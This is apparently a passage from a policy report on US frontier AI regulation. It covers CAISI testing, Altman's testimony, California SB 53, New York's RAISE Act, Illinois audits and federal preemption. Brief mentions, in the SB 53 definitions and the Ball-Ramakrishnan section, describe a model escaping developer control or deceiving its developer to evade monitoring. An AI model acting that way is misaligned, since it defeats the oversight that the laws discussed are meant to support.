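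The plan's third policy affecting frontier developers was testing. In June the Commerce Department had renamed the AI Safety Institute, which Biden had created, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The plan assigned CAISI to work with frontier developers to examine their models for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. CAISI would also test Chinese models for security flaws and signs of government influence.

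This was closer to Biden's policy than the new name suggested. Buchanan described the old institute as focused purely on national security and entirely voluntary, with agreements covering Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. But under Biden the government also had a legal right to the largest developers' test results. After the repeal, it learned only what companies agreed to share, and those with alarming results and a product to sell had the most reason to withhold them.

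Brookings (2025) criticised the plan for letting AI firms "make their own rulebook" on most matters while imposing ideological expectations on them. On the day of the plan's release, Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in government, which required models bought by agencies to be politically neutral. The administration was therefore willing to use federal power to influence models' output, even as it gave up the power to demand information about their dangers.

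### Altman's second testimony

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, almost two years after he had proposed a licensing agency. This time he testified before the Commerce Committee, at a hearing on winning the AI race called by its chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas. Altman now said that requiring government approval before releasing powerful models would be disastrous for American leadership. He wanted a single, light federal framework and feared that different rules in each state would slow companies down.

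He told the senators that the American lead over China was not large, and that the country needed more chips, data centres and electricity to keep it. He still thought some policy was good, but said he had become more afraid of rules going too far as he learned more about how the world works.

These reasons don't fully explain the change. In 2023 Altman told senators that existing models did not need a licensing agency but that systems approaching AGI would. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, so by his own earlier test the time for licensing was getting closer. His position had already partly changed by December 2024, when he told Bari Weiss of The Free Press that safety rules should bind only OpenAI and a few other frontier developers, and that models had not yet reached the level where such rules were needed.

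If Altman had wanted licences in 2023 to keep rivals out, as his critics said, he should have wanted them even more in 2025, when xAI and DeepSeek were catching up. He may have changed his mind about the costs of licensing. He may also have seen that Republicans controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress, and that asking them for a licensing agency would only annoy them. It is impossible to tell from his testimony which of these motives mattered. Microsoft, which had endorsed the Blumenthal-Hawley licensing plan, made a similar shift. Its president, Brad Smith, told the same hearing that the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted most widely would win the race.

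### From licensing to the race with China

In 2023 most participants in the Senate's debate accepted that the federal government should act on frontier models, and they argued over licences, disclosure and lawsuits. By the summer of 2025, supporters of any new duty first had to explain why it would not help China. The accusation of regulatory capture, which investors had earlier made in essays, was also coming from the White House. In October, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Semafor, which reported the attack, thought Anthropic's leaders sincerely believed their warnings.

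Andreessen had noticed two years earlier that China was a useful argument. Fortune (2023) reported him saying that he could have two very different conversations about AI with the same person in Washington, depending on whether China came up. When it didn't, the official was usually hostile to technology companies.

Concern about China was not new, though, and both parties shared it. Buchanan told Klein that American leadership in AI was fundamental to national security, and Biden's officials had used that aim to justify the chip controls and the Diffusion Rule. Trump's officials used it to justify removing rules at home and selling American technology more widely abroad. In April 2025 they restricted sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a less powerful AI chip, but in July they agreed to allow them again. The goal of beating China therefore did little to determine how closely the government should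 supervise American developers, since a dangerous model could also threaten national security.

The administration reached that conclusion itself in 2026, when it began reviewing frontier models before release. By June, executives who had backed Trump's deregulation were calling his improvised controls worse than anything Biden had proposed, according to *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026). Altman adapted again, telling reporters in July that he supported federal legislation on AI and cybersecurity (PYMNTS, *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit*). In September, he described the government's voluntary review of OpenAI's next model as a "productive process" (Axios, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026).

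## California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, Governor Newsom asked three academics to advise California on frontier AI. A year later he signed SB 53, which makes the largest developers publish their safety practices but leaves them to decide which models are safe to release. New York rewrote its RAISE Act to match, and Illinois added a requirement for independent audits.

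### The California report

The three academics were Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed SB 1047. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) set out the group's conclusions on 17 June 2025, after more than 60 people and organisations had commented on a draft. It took no position on any specific bill.

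Bommasani and colleagues mainly advised requiring more openness. Developers already produce most of the relevant information for their own use, so publishing it is a small burden, and they can give the most sensitive parts to the government in confidence. The group also recommended legal protection for whistleblowers and for outsiders who test models. It wanted developers to report harmful incidents and users to have a way to report them too. The list of reportable harms should start narrow, because officials in other fields have sometimes received too many trivial reports to notice the serious ones.

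On thresholds, the report compared four things that a law could measure:

- the developer, by its number of employees or its revenue;
- the cost of the model, usually by training compute;
- the model's abilities, by its results on tests for dangerous skills;
- the model's impact, by how many people or businesses use it.

If a law covers developers based on their models' abilities or number of users, they would learn late that it applies to them, because they can test abilities only during or after training and count users only after release. A developer that releases open weights may never know how many users it has. Bommasani and colleagues also wanted outsiders to be able to check whether a law covers a company. They pointed to earlier AI regulation in New York, where companies decided for themselves whether they were covered and very few reported anything.

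The report advised against ordinary measures of company size, which could miss a small developer with a risky model, such as DeepSeek, and include a huge company in another industry that was only experimenting with AI. Like Heim and Koessler, it favoured using compute only as a first filter. Capability tests and user counts match the purpose of safety rules more closely, but experts had not agreed on which tests to trust. The report therefore urged legislators to allow for changes to both the threshold and the measure itself.

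### What SB 53 requires

Senator Wiener's new bill adopted key elements of the report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that the state Senate gave final approval by 29 votes to 8. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

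The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has two tiers. It defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. Every such developer must:

- publish a short report with each new frontier model, giving its intended uses, any restrictions on use and a way to contact the company;
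- report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk;
- refrain from punishing safety staff who report a serious danger or a breach of the law.

A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must also:

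- publish a safety framework and follow it, explaining how it tests for dangerous abilities, protects unreleased weights and decides whether to release a model;
- review the framework every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days;
- summarise its risk assessments in the report on each new model, and say how far outsiders were involved;
- send the state regular summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally;
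- give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns, with monthly updates on the company's response.

SB 53 uses its revenue test only to assign the heavier duties, though summaries of the law, including CSIS's, often treat the test as a condition for any coverage. In practice the difference is small, because the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer that failed to report an incident would break the law but would not face these fines. Its employees could still sue it for retaliation.

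SB 53 drops SB 1047's ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, along with its shutdown requirement and its requirements for computing clusters. A developer can be fined for breaking the promises in its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise less. The law limits this by listing ten subjects that the framework must address, but it does not set a level of safety that models must meet.

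The fines are also low, at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold. SB 1047 would have allowed a $10 million fine for a violation that caused harm if the developer had spent $100 million on the training run. Public embarrassment, or losing a customer who reads the framework, may therefore deter a large developer more than the fine does.

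The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow, as the report had advised, but it leaves out some events that officials would want to know about. The theft of a frontier model's weights, even by a foreign government, would count only if it led to death or injury. A model that deceived its developer to evade monitoring would count even if nobody was hurt, provided that this happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increased catastrophic risk. The whistleblower section is also narrow, covering only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, although other staff keep their rights under general California law.

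From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer, but only the legislature can change them. This follows the report's advice to keep thresholds current, though the process could be slow when a new training method spreads within months.

### New York's rewritten law

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, while California was still amending SB 53. That version of RAISE was closer to SB 1047. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) explains that the bill covered developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models, defined as models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. The bill also covered models distilled from a frontier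 model if their compute cost at least $5 million, a provision CSIS attributes to concern about DeepSeek. It barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amend it. In a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill as passed would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

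The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* amended the RAISE Act by replacing the text Governor Hochul had signed in December with one that copies most of SB 53, including its two tiers. The new text drops the ban on unreasonably risky releases and the rule on distilled models, and it cuts the maximum fines by 90%. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

New York's law still differs from California's. RAISE requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to believe it happened, while California allows 15 days after discovery. RAISE also has no whistleblower section, which CSIS called a missed opportunity because such protection imposes little burden and can give an early warning. Employees are the most likely to notice when a company ignores its own framework.

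New York also went further than California by requiring large frontier developers to register. They may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a statement naming their main owners and contacts. They must also pay a share of the cost of a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can write rules and add reporting requirements. Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed both registration and licensing in 2023. New York requires only registration, so the office cannot refuse a filing because it considers the developer's model dangerous.

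### Illinois and the audit requirement

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315 in the summer of 2026. It was the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*.

California and New York both considered requiring audits but dropped the idea. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have delayed its audit requirement until 2030 to give a young auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law instead requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators.

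Illinois will require large frontier developers to have a yearly audit from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify as such, if that is later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Senate-passed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have technical expertise and no financial interest in the developer, and its fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see the unredacted safety documents. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

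The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's safety provisions, including its own framework, but does not certify that a model is safe. A developer with weak standards could therefore pass if it followed them carefully. An audit would still give outsiders a reason to believe claims they cannot check themselves, such as how well a company guards its weights.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
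|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the main duties | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Company filings and fees | No | Yes | Yes, from 2027 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

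The three laws share definitions and most of their wording, so a large developer can write one framework for all of them. The developer's extra costs come mainly from Illinois's audits, the filings and the shorter deadlines.

### The case for regulating companies

All three laws start with a model's training compute. In July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a law should start with the company instead. Dean Ball joined the White House science office after co-writing the paper, so the idea had a supporter close to the administration's deregulatory policy.

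They argued in part that compute is a weak measure of a model's ability, and that reasoning models had made it weaker. They added that legislators would have to settle many technical details, such as whether to count a failed training run that engineers restart. If states settled these differently, the same model could be covered in one state and exempt in another. Companies could also arrange their training to stay just below the threshold.

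Their more original argument is that a law about individual models could miss dangers that do not come from any single model. A developer might fail to protect a secret training method, and a foreign government could use it to build its own powerful model. An employee might sabotage the systems that monitor for danger. A company might run hundreds of small models together, each below the compute threshold, and get abilities that none of them has alone.

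A law could instead apply when a model shows a dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan warned that this would give developers a reason not to look for such abilities. The public still depends on developers to discover them, so everyone could end up less informed.

They also rejected regulating uses, the approach IBM and Howard had favoured. A hospital or bank cannot easily detect that a model learned during training to deceive people. Rules on use can also burden far more businesses than rules on developers. Their example was Texas's HB 1709, a 2025 bill that required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs, loans and other services. A firm that advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed both, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. The example shows that a badly drafted definition can cover too many businesses,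 though a narrower bill could cover only final decisions on hiring or credit.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compared their approach to bank regulation. A drug stays much the same after it leaves the factory, so a regulator can approve it as a product. A bank's products can become dangerous overnight if the bank is badly run, so regulators supervise the bank itself. They thought frontier AI was more like banking, because developers keep changing their models and the systems around them.

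Their sample law would cover anyone that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or planned to spend that much in the current one. The figure is illustrative. The number of companies with such budgets changes more slowly than training methods do, and legislators can understand a budget more easily than a count of operations. The same trigger could bring a company under disclosure rules like SB 53's or under supervision as intensive as that of a nuclear power station.

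A company might try to avoid regulation by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expected evasion to be obvious because the firms would be few and well known. SB 53 likewise counts the revenue of a company's affiliates.

A small firm with a dangerous model is a more serious problem. If abilities that now require a billion-dollar budget become cheap, the rule would miss many companies that have them. Ball and Ramakrishnan admitted they had no very good answer. Strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' cooperation. They suggested spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure and argued that the largest developers would still need rules of their own, since new dangers would probably appear there first.

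SB 53 is partly entity-based. Developers above a revenue threshold have heavier duties, and the frameworks the law requires must cover company practices such as internal governance. But it protects model weights more explicitly than secret training methods, and developers still have to decide when a modified model is different enough to need a new report. Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid that problem by having companies report at regular intervals and whenever they make a major decision, whether or not they call the result a new model.

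### Four triggers applied to four companies

Four imaginary companies have the following models and budgets, with training costs at the chip speed and $2 hourly price used earlier for SB 1047:

- A start-up has revenue of $40 million and spends $300 million a year on AI research. It has trained one large model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which took about 83 million chip-hours and cost $167 million.
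- A rich technology firm has revenue of $50 billion and spends $2 billion a year on general-purpose AI research. Its only model is small but very capable. Training it took 2 × 10^25 operations and cost about $28 million.
- A leading laboratory has revenue of $10 billion and spends $8 billion a year on AI research. It trained its newest model with 5 × 10^26 operations, at a cost of about $694 million.
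- A small firm has revenue of $5 million. It has distilled a model that can help users make a biological weapon, using 10^24 operations at a cost of about $1.4 million.

| Company | 10^26 operations alone | SB 1047's double test | SB 53 | $1 billion research test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with one large model | Covered | Covered | Basic duties only | Exempt |
| Rich firm with a small, capable model | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Covered |
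| Leading laboratory | Covered | Covered | All duties | Covered |
| Small firm with a dangerous model | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

The start-up's position depends most on the choice of trigger. At $1 per chip-hour, its run would cost $83 million, so SB 1047's double test would exempt it. SB 53 would keep it in the lower tier at any chip price until its revenue passed $500 million. This helps a new competitor, but a developer can be very well funded long before it sells much. When xAI released Grok 3, most of its money came from investors. If SB 53 had been in force, it would probably still have treated xAI as a large developer, because the law combines the revenue of companies under common control and Elon Musk also controlled the social network X.

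Combining tests can exempt companies that one test alone would cover, as the rich firm shows. Bommasani and colleagues had warned that a test of company size could include large firms with little involvement in AI. SB 53 avoids this by also requiring a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a company must meet both conditions to receive the heavier duties. But SB 53 places no duties on the rich firm, whose model falls below that threshold, although the firm can easily afford a safety team and its model may be dangerous. The $1 billion test covers the firm, but would not if it had bought its model from another company and spent less on research.

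None of the four triggers covers the small firm. A law could cover it by requiring tests for dangerous abilities in models of any size, but someone would then have to screen many harmless models. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models may become dangerous enough to need another law.

### Whether exemptions keep firms small

A size exemption protects small firms, but it can also discourage them from growing. The best-known evidence comes from France, where many labour rules take effect at 50 employees. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied French firms from 1995 to 2007. They found a cluster of firms just below the threshold and far fewer just above it than the pattern among smaller firms would predict. They estimated that the rules were equivalent to a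 2.3% tax on labour for firms above the threshold and cost the French economy about 3.4% of GDP, mostly through higher unemployment.

The second figure depends on assumptions about how slowly French wages adjust. Some of the cluster may also come from firms that falsely report 49 employees, avoiding the rules without staying small. Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and colleagues compared different official records and found that many firms near the threshold under-reported their workforce.

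American financial audit rules are a closer comparison with Illinois's law. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, regulators delayed some requirements for companies whose publicly held shares were worth less than $75 million. Feng Gao, Joanna Shuang Wu and Jerold Zimmerman found in a 2009 study that companies near this threshold invested less and paid more cash to shareholders, which helped them stay below it.

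These studies show that companies respond to thresholds when crossing one is expensive and staying below it is easy. SB 53's revenue threshold meets neither condition. Suppose the heavier duties and an Illinois audit together cost $3 million a year. A developer that held its revenue at $490 million instead of growing to $600 million would give up $110 million in sales. Even at a 10% profit margin, it would lose $11 million to save $3 million, which investors in a fast-growing AI company would be unlikely to accept.

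The compute threshold is easier to stay under. A developer planning a run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations could cut it by 6% and fall below the threshold with only a slightly weaker model. A start-up would gain little, because SB 53's basic duties are light, but a company with revenue above $500 million could avoid the framework and the audits by keeping every model below 10^26. Outsiders would struggle to detect this because they can usually only estimate training compute.

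The evidence therefore supports general concerns about thresholds more than the claim that SB 53 holds back start-ups. A licence that delayed a product for months would give companies a much stronger reason to stay below the threshold than SB 53 does.

### David Sacks and Anthropic

Two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark wrote in an essay that he was both optimistic about AI and deeply afraid of it. On 14 October 2025 David Sacks replied on X, accusing Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture. He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups.

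Clark told reporters that he found the attack perplexing. Amodei replied in a longer statement on 21 October that Anthropic preferred a single federal standard but had supported SB 53 because Congress had not passed one. He stressed that the law exempted companies with revenue below $500 million and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers.

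Amodei's description of the exemption was too broad, since SB 53 gives some duties to every developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations. His point about customers is also incomplete because it leaves out start-ups that train their own frontier models. Anthropic sells to start-ups that build applications, which have no duties under SB 53, but those that train frontier models are competitors, and Anthropic could benefit from rules that slowed them down.

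SB 53 would be a poor tool for that purpose, however. It does not require developers to get permission, cannot delay a release and puts its heaviest duties on Anthropic itself. The California Legislature's *SB 53* analysis lists the bill's sponsors as Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, which are advocacy groups, not AI companies. Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, eight months after Wiener introduced it. Sacks's claim about a "frenzy" also overstates Anthropic's influence. Bommasani and colleagues counted hundreds of AI bills across a large majority of states in 2024, on subjects such as requiring chatbots to identify themselves and discrimination by algorithms.

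Anthropic did have influence and something to gain. In July 2025 it published a proposal for a transparency law that would apply only to the largest developers, and much of SB 53 resembles it. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, a report by the local radio station Rewind 93.5, lists Anthropic among those whose concerns led Illinois legislators to clarify who could conduct audits and how they would protect trade secrets. Anthropic already published a safety framework, so SB 53 required little new work from it, while large rivals that disclosed less had more to do.

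That advantage is over other large companies, and it comes from making them publish what Anthropic published voluntarily. Start-ups would have better grounds for Sacks's complaint if legislators later lowered the revenue threshold or turned the published frameworks into conditions for release. Sacks and other federal officials wanted to stop states from passing such laws at all.

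## The attempts to override state AI laws

From 2025 the White House, leading Republicans in Congress and several of the largest AI companies tried to replace the states' AI laws with a single national policy. This would have centralised rule-making without limiting the number of AI developers. The first attempt, a ten-year ban on state regulation, included no federal rules to replace the state laws.

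### What Congress can do to state law

The US Constitution puts valid federal law above state law. Congress can therefore expressly bar states from regulating a subject, and courts will set aside a state law that conflicts with a federal one. A federal agency can override state law through its own regulations, but only where Congress has given it power over the subject. In 2025 there was still little federal AI law for state laws to conflict with.

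Congress can write national rules that set a minimum and let states go further, or rules that set a maximum no state may exceed. It can also forbid state rules without replacing them. Or it can offer money to states that give up their laws, though a state can refuse the money if it cares more about its law.

### The moratorium of 2025

House Republicans put the ban, known as the moratorium, into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's large tax and spending bill. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the ban would have broadly stopped states from enforcing laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. States could have kept laws that made AI easier to build or use. The ban would have blocked New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53, then still bills, along with rules on hiring software and chatbots.

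The House passed the whole bill on 22 May 2025 by 215 votes to 214, with no Democratic votes. Members were voting mainly on taxes and health spending. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, later said she had not known about the AI provision and would have opposed it.

Senate Republicans used a budget procedure that lets a simple majority pass a bill, but only if each provision affects federal spending or revenue. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition on broadband grants. His first version applied to a $42 billion programme. A later version applied to a new $500 million fund, although opponents thought its wording still put the larger sum at risk. Split equally among the fifty states, the new fund would have provided $10 million each, which would have been very unlikely to persuade California to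 give up a law it wanted.

The moratorium divided both the industry and the Republican Party. Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google supported it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The age of AI is here*, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued against it in the *New York Times*. Seventeen Republican governors asked Congress to drop it. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, which protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, first negotiated a compromise with Cruz. It would have cut the ban to five years and spared laws on child safety and on people's names and likenesses, as long as they did not unduly burden AI. She abandoned the deal on 30 June and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, in moving to strike the provision.

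The Senate struck the proposed moratorium on state AI laws on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it, and Ted Cruz voted to remove his own proposal. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because once Marsha Blackburn had withdrawn her support, the remaining supporters expected to lose and had no reason to go on record for an unpopular cause. Blackburn did not object to national rules in principle and later proposed her own federal AI framework.

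### The order of December 2025

In the autumn, Republican leaders tried to add a similar ban to the annual defence bill, and failed. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", which used the powers that he already had:

- The Attorney General would set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department would publish a list of state laws that it considered onerous.
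- States with such laws could lose some of their remaining broadband money, and other agencies would consider similar conditions on grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override state ones.
- The FTC would explain when a state law that makes a model alter truthful answers conflicts with the federal ban on deceiving consumers.
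- White House advisers would draft legislation for Congress.

None of this cancelled a state law, because a president can direct federal lawyers and agencies but cannot forbid a state to enforce its own statute. The task force could only ask judges to strike laws down. One of its main arguments, that state laws burden trade between states, had become harder to win after *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork even though nearly all the farmers it affected were in other states. Agencies can attach conditions to grants only as far as Congress allows. An FTC policy statement does not bind a court, and the FCC's authority over communications probably does not extend to the training of AI models.

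The order could still discourage state legislators, who had to weigh the risk of a lawsuit and lost grants. The only example it named was a 2024 Colorado law against discrimination by automated systems. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over that law, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. In May, before any court had ruled on whether the law was constitutional, Colorado replaced it with a narrower one. The lawsuit probably hastened the change, but legislators had already postponed the law once, and the governor had wanted to amend it since he signed it.

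The order did less to stop frontier laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a week later, and by October 2026 California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws that AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. The Washington Examiner reported pushback against the order from California and Florida, whose governors, Gavin Newsom and Republican Ron DeSantis, were equally hesitant to let the federal government take the lead.

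### Who pays for fifty sets of rules

Supporters of preemption often argue that it helps small companies. Mark Jamison of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, told the Washington Examiner that someone in Florida can use AI to serve customers in Missouri, Kansas and South Dakota, but must be "pretty big" to adapt the service to each state's rules. Kevin Frazier, who favours a fiercely competitive frontier, warned of 50 complex, vague and perhaps contradictory laws.

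Differing state laws multiply the fixed costs that weigh most on small firms, which supports the case for overriding those laws. If each law cost $50,000 a year to follow, a company with $10 million in annual sales would spend $1 million, a tenth of its revenue, to comply in twenty states. The cost would be lower if the laws were nearly identical, because most of the work would carry over from one state to the next.

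Frontier-safety laws, however, almost never cover small companies. SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois apply only to developers above the compute threshold, so Jamison's business in Florida could use AI in all three states without having to produce a safety framework for any of them. The laws are also so similar that even OpenAI or Google would have few differences between them to deal with.

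Laws on how businesses use AI can cover companies that don't develop it. A rule on automated hiring can apply to any employer that buys the software, and a chatbot law can apply to any shop with a chatbot on its website. Legislators often exempt the smallest businesses from some duties, but each state sets its own threshold, so a company must still find out whether it is exempt. Small developers can face similar problems. California's AB 2013 requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to the public to publish a summary of its training data, with no exemption for small firms. A start-up that retrains an open-weight model and sells the result may have to comply.

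Small firms therefore have a sound case for uniform rules on AI use and routine disclosures, but not for removing the frontier laws, because almost all small firms are already exempt from them. Frontier developers would save the most if those laws were removed.

Jamison wanted a national policy "that says we're not going to regulate AI", with harms left to the courts. That would spare small firms the most paperwork. But someone would have to prove harm after the fact, which works better for a wrongly rejected loan application than for an engineered epidemic. States also give Congress evidence about which rules work. CSIS observed that the states' most burdensome proposals had failed while moderate ones became law, and argued that Congress should draw on those experiments in a federal statute.

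### The White House recommendations and the draft Act

In March 2026, the White House sent Congress legislative recommendations for a light national framework that would override existing and future state laws the administration considered cumbersome. States could no longer regulate the development of AI models or punish developers for crimes that other people commit with them. States would keep general laws on matters such as fraud and child protection, control over where companies build data centres, and rules for their own use of AI. The White House also opposed creating a new federal regulator for AI.

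On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It offered much more in return for preemption than the moratorium had. Large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million, would have to publish safety frameworks covering much the same subjects as California's, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). All frontier developers would have to publish a report with each new model and notify CAISI of critical safety incidents by the same deadlines as in California.

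The audits would be stricter than those in Illinois. Each large developer would hire a CAISI-licensed auditor within a year of the Act's passage and every six months after that. The auditor would check compliance, as in Illinois, but would also judge whether the developer's precautions against catastrophic risks were adequate, and so could report that the company's own standards were too weak. CAISI could order extra audits after an incident, and fines could reach $1 million for each day of a violation.

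The draft would also have placed fewer duties on small developers than the state laws do. As the Future of Privacy Forum pointed out, the draft defined a frontier developer as one with revenue above $50 million, whereas the states apply their basic duties at any revenue. The hypothetical start-up in the previous section, with $40 million in revenue and one very large model, has some duties under SB 53 but would have had none under the draft.

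In exchange, states could not have enforced laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. They could still have regulated what happens after release, including how companies offer and use AI. The effect on small firms would have been very different from that of the moratorium:

| State law | Does it reach small firms? | Under the 2025 moratorium | Under the draft Act |
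|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-safety laws in California, New York and Illinois | Almost never | Blocked | Replaced by federal duties for three years |
| California's AB 2013, on training data | Yes | Blocked | Blocked for three years |
| Laws on the use of AI, such as rules for hiring software | Yes | Blocked | Mostly still in force |

The draft would have overridden laws like AB 2013 but left in place the other state rules that cost small businesses the most. It would also have given frontier developers a single set of duties, which may be good policy because one well-staffed federal office can probably judge a frontier model better than several state offices can. But that change would do little for a shop that uses a chatbot, and the patchwork argument is a poor reason for it.

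The line between development and use would also have caused disputes. A state could have required a chatbot to tell users that it is not human, since that concerns how a company offers the product. The Future of Privacy Forum thought a law requiring changes to how a developer trained or tested the model would be harder to classify. Courts would have had to settle such cases, and the preemption might have expired before they did.

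Safety groups welcomed parts of the draft but not the preemption. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that it would turn the present minimum for state laws into "a federal ceiling". NetChoice, a technology trade group, generally supported the draft but called the auditing regime aggressive. A few days after the draft appeared, EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) said Congress was unlikely to pass any sweeping AI law that year.

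### The FRONTIER Act and the Senate talks

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). They had narrowed the preemption after seven weeks of comments, and the consumer group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the draft, endorsed the bill. In *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from Lori Trahan's office, one sponsor, Scott Franklin of Florida, said that coverage would depend on substantial spending on AI research and development, which he believed would spare start-ups "unnecessary federal red tape". Ball and Ramakrishnan had proposed that kind of trigger a year earlier.

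Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill still overrode state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The lack of a reporting channel matters more if the bill also displaces California's law, which lets safety staff report dangers to the state.

Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, including one that would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits from advanced developers. None had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

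Meanwhile, Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a stronger bill, which would make developers design their most advanced models to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in court. The bill would also override state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed these terms from a Reuters report and noted that the negotiators had published no text and still disagreed over who should test the models. Fifteen months earlier, Cruz had tried to stop states from regulating AI and had offered no federal safety rules. He was now discussing a power close to the licensing that Altman had requested in 2023.

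### The rival political committees

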